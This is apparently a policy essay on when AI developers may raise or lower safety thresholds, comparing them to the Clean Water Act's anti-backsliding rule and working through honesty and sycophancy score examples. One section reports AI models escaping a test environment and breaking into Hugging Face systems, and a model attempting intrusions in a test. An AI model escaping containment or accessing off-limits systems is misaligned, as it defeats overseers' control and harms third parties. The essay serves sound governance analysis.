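Top Runner shows how a standard can rise. The US Clean Water Act also restricts how one can fall. Factories and sewage plants need permits to discharge into rivers, and in 1987 Congress added a rule against backsliding. When a permit comes up for renewal, the regulator generally can't replace its limits with weaker ones. The main exceptions apply when

- the plant has changed substantially since it got the permit
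- new information would have justified a weaker limit at the time
- the regulator made a technical or legal mistake
- an event outside the plant's control makes a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy
- the plant installed and properly ran the required equipment but still could not meet the limit.

Even then, the new limit can't be weaker than current national standards for that kind of plant, or cause the river to fall short of its water quality standards.

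Most of these exceptions have a counterpart in model releases. For example, a mistake in a permit is like a faulty honesty test. The last exception fits less well, because a town can't easily stop producing sewage, but a developer that has tried and failed to make a new model honest can usually keep the old one. The list has no exception for a plant whose competitors pollute more. The Act also does not count revised test methods as new information, so a regulator can't weaken a limit just because it has a new method. A developer should likewise have to show that the old floor was wrong, and not just that it has a new test.

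### How AI companies have changed their standards

OpenAI tightened its standards after its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "strengthened alignment training and thresholds" among the changes the company made.

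According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, not only before a release. It also monitors more of its training and testing, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many smaller research projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard.

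The delays and computing costs suggest that the tighter standards were more than symbolic. But OpenAI did not publish the old or new alignment thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far it raised them or whether it later lowers them. It did publish some results. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

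In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI also reserved the right to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

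This reasoning makes sense for some severe risks. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, withholding a second model that could provide those instructions prevents less harm. The argument is much weaker for sycophancy, because a model that flatters its users harms them whether or not a rival's model flatters other people.

A rival can still matter if a strict floor drives users away. Suppose a developer's model is sycophantic in 5% of conversations and its rival's in 15%. The developer could keep every user by releasing a more agreeable model with a rate of 8%. Keeping the current model would still expose users to less sycophancy overall if fewer than 30% of them would leave for the rival. A developer that lowers a sycophancy floor because of competition should have evidence that enough users would otherwise leave.

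Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones ahead, but the new condition removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. When OpenAI paused some of its training that August, Anthropic did not follow. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the kinds of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

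These changes mainly concern severe risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, rather than sycophancy. They show that companies will both raise and lower their standards, but not how a company would treat a numerical floor for sycophancy.

### When a lower floor is justified

A faulty test can justify lowering a floor. Suppose 4% of the questions in an honesty test have errors that make every answer count as a lie. A model that is honest on 85% of the other questions will score 81.6%. The developer should remove the bad questions and keep the floor at 85%. If it can't do that in time, it can lower the floor to 81.6% until it does, because a model will still have to be honest on 85% of the valid questions to pass.

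If the judge was too lenient, whether to change the floor depends on how the developer chose it. Suppose the old judge missed 30% of lies and a new one catches them all. A model that scored 85 under the old judge will score about 78.6 under the new one. If the developer set the floor at an earlier model's score of 85, it can lower the floor to 78.6 and still require the same behavior. If it chose 85 because it would tolerate lies in at most 15% of answers, the floor should stay at 85, and the new scores show that some earlier models should not have passed.

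New evidence about harm can also justify a change. The medicines chatbot's limit of 2% assumed one hospital admission per 1,000 sycophantic answers. If good evidence later showed one admission per 2,000, the same tolerance for harm would permit a rate of 4%. Evidence of one per 500 should cut the permitted rate to 1%, and a developer that accepts only evidence for raising the rate is using it as an excuse to relax the standard.

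Neither a rival's launch nor the downside of a delay is evidence that a floor was wrong. If a model that doesn't meet the floor would prevent a serious emergency, the developer can release it under a temporary override without changing the floor.

A developer is most likely to find a fault in its test just after a model has failed. Suppose a judge marks 845 of a model's 1,000 answers as honest, which puts the model half a point below a floor of 85%. Staff recheck the 155 answers marked as lies and find that 10 were honest. The score rises to 85.5% and the model passes. But if they had also rechecked the other 845 answers, they might have found 12 lies that the judge had missed. The corrected score would then be 84.3%, and the model would still fail.

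A procedure for lowering a floor should therefore make it hard to look only for helpful mistakes:

1. The person who proposes the change gives a written reason from a list that the developer published in advance, such as a faulty test or new evidence about harm.
2. Reviewers outside the launch team check the evidence. If the test is in question, they examine passing and failing answers in the same way, without knowing which model wrote them.
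3. The developer runs the current model and the best earlier release on the corrected test, so that everyone can see whether the new number requires better or worse behavior than the old one.
4. A floor that permits worse behavior applies only to models whose training begins after the decision. A correction that keeps the same real standard can apply at once.
5. The developer publishes both numbers, the reason and the names of any models that pass only because of the change.

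The fourth step best distinguishes a justified change from a convenient one. A developer that believes its floor is too strict will still want to lower it for future models, even if the model awaiting release can't benefit. If the developer loses interest at that point, it probably wanted the change only to get that model released.
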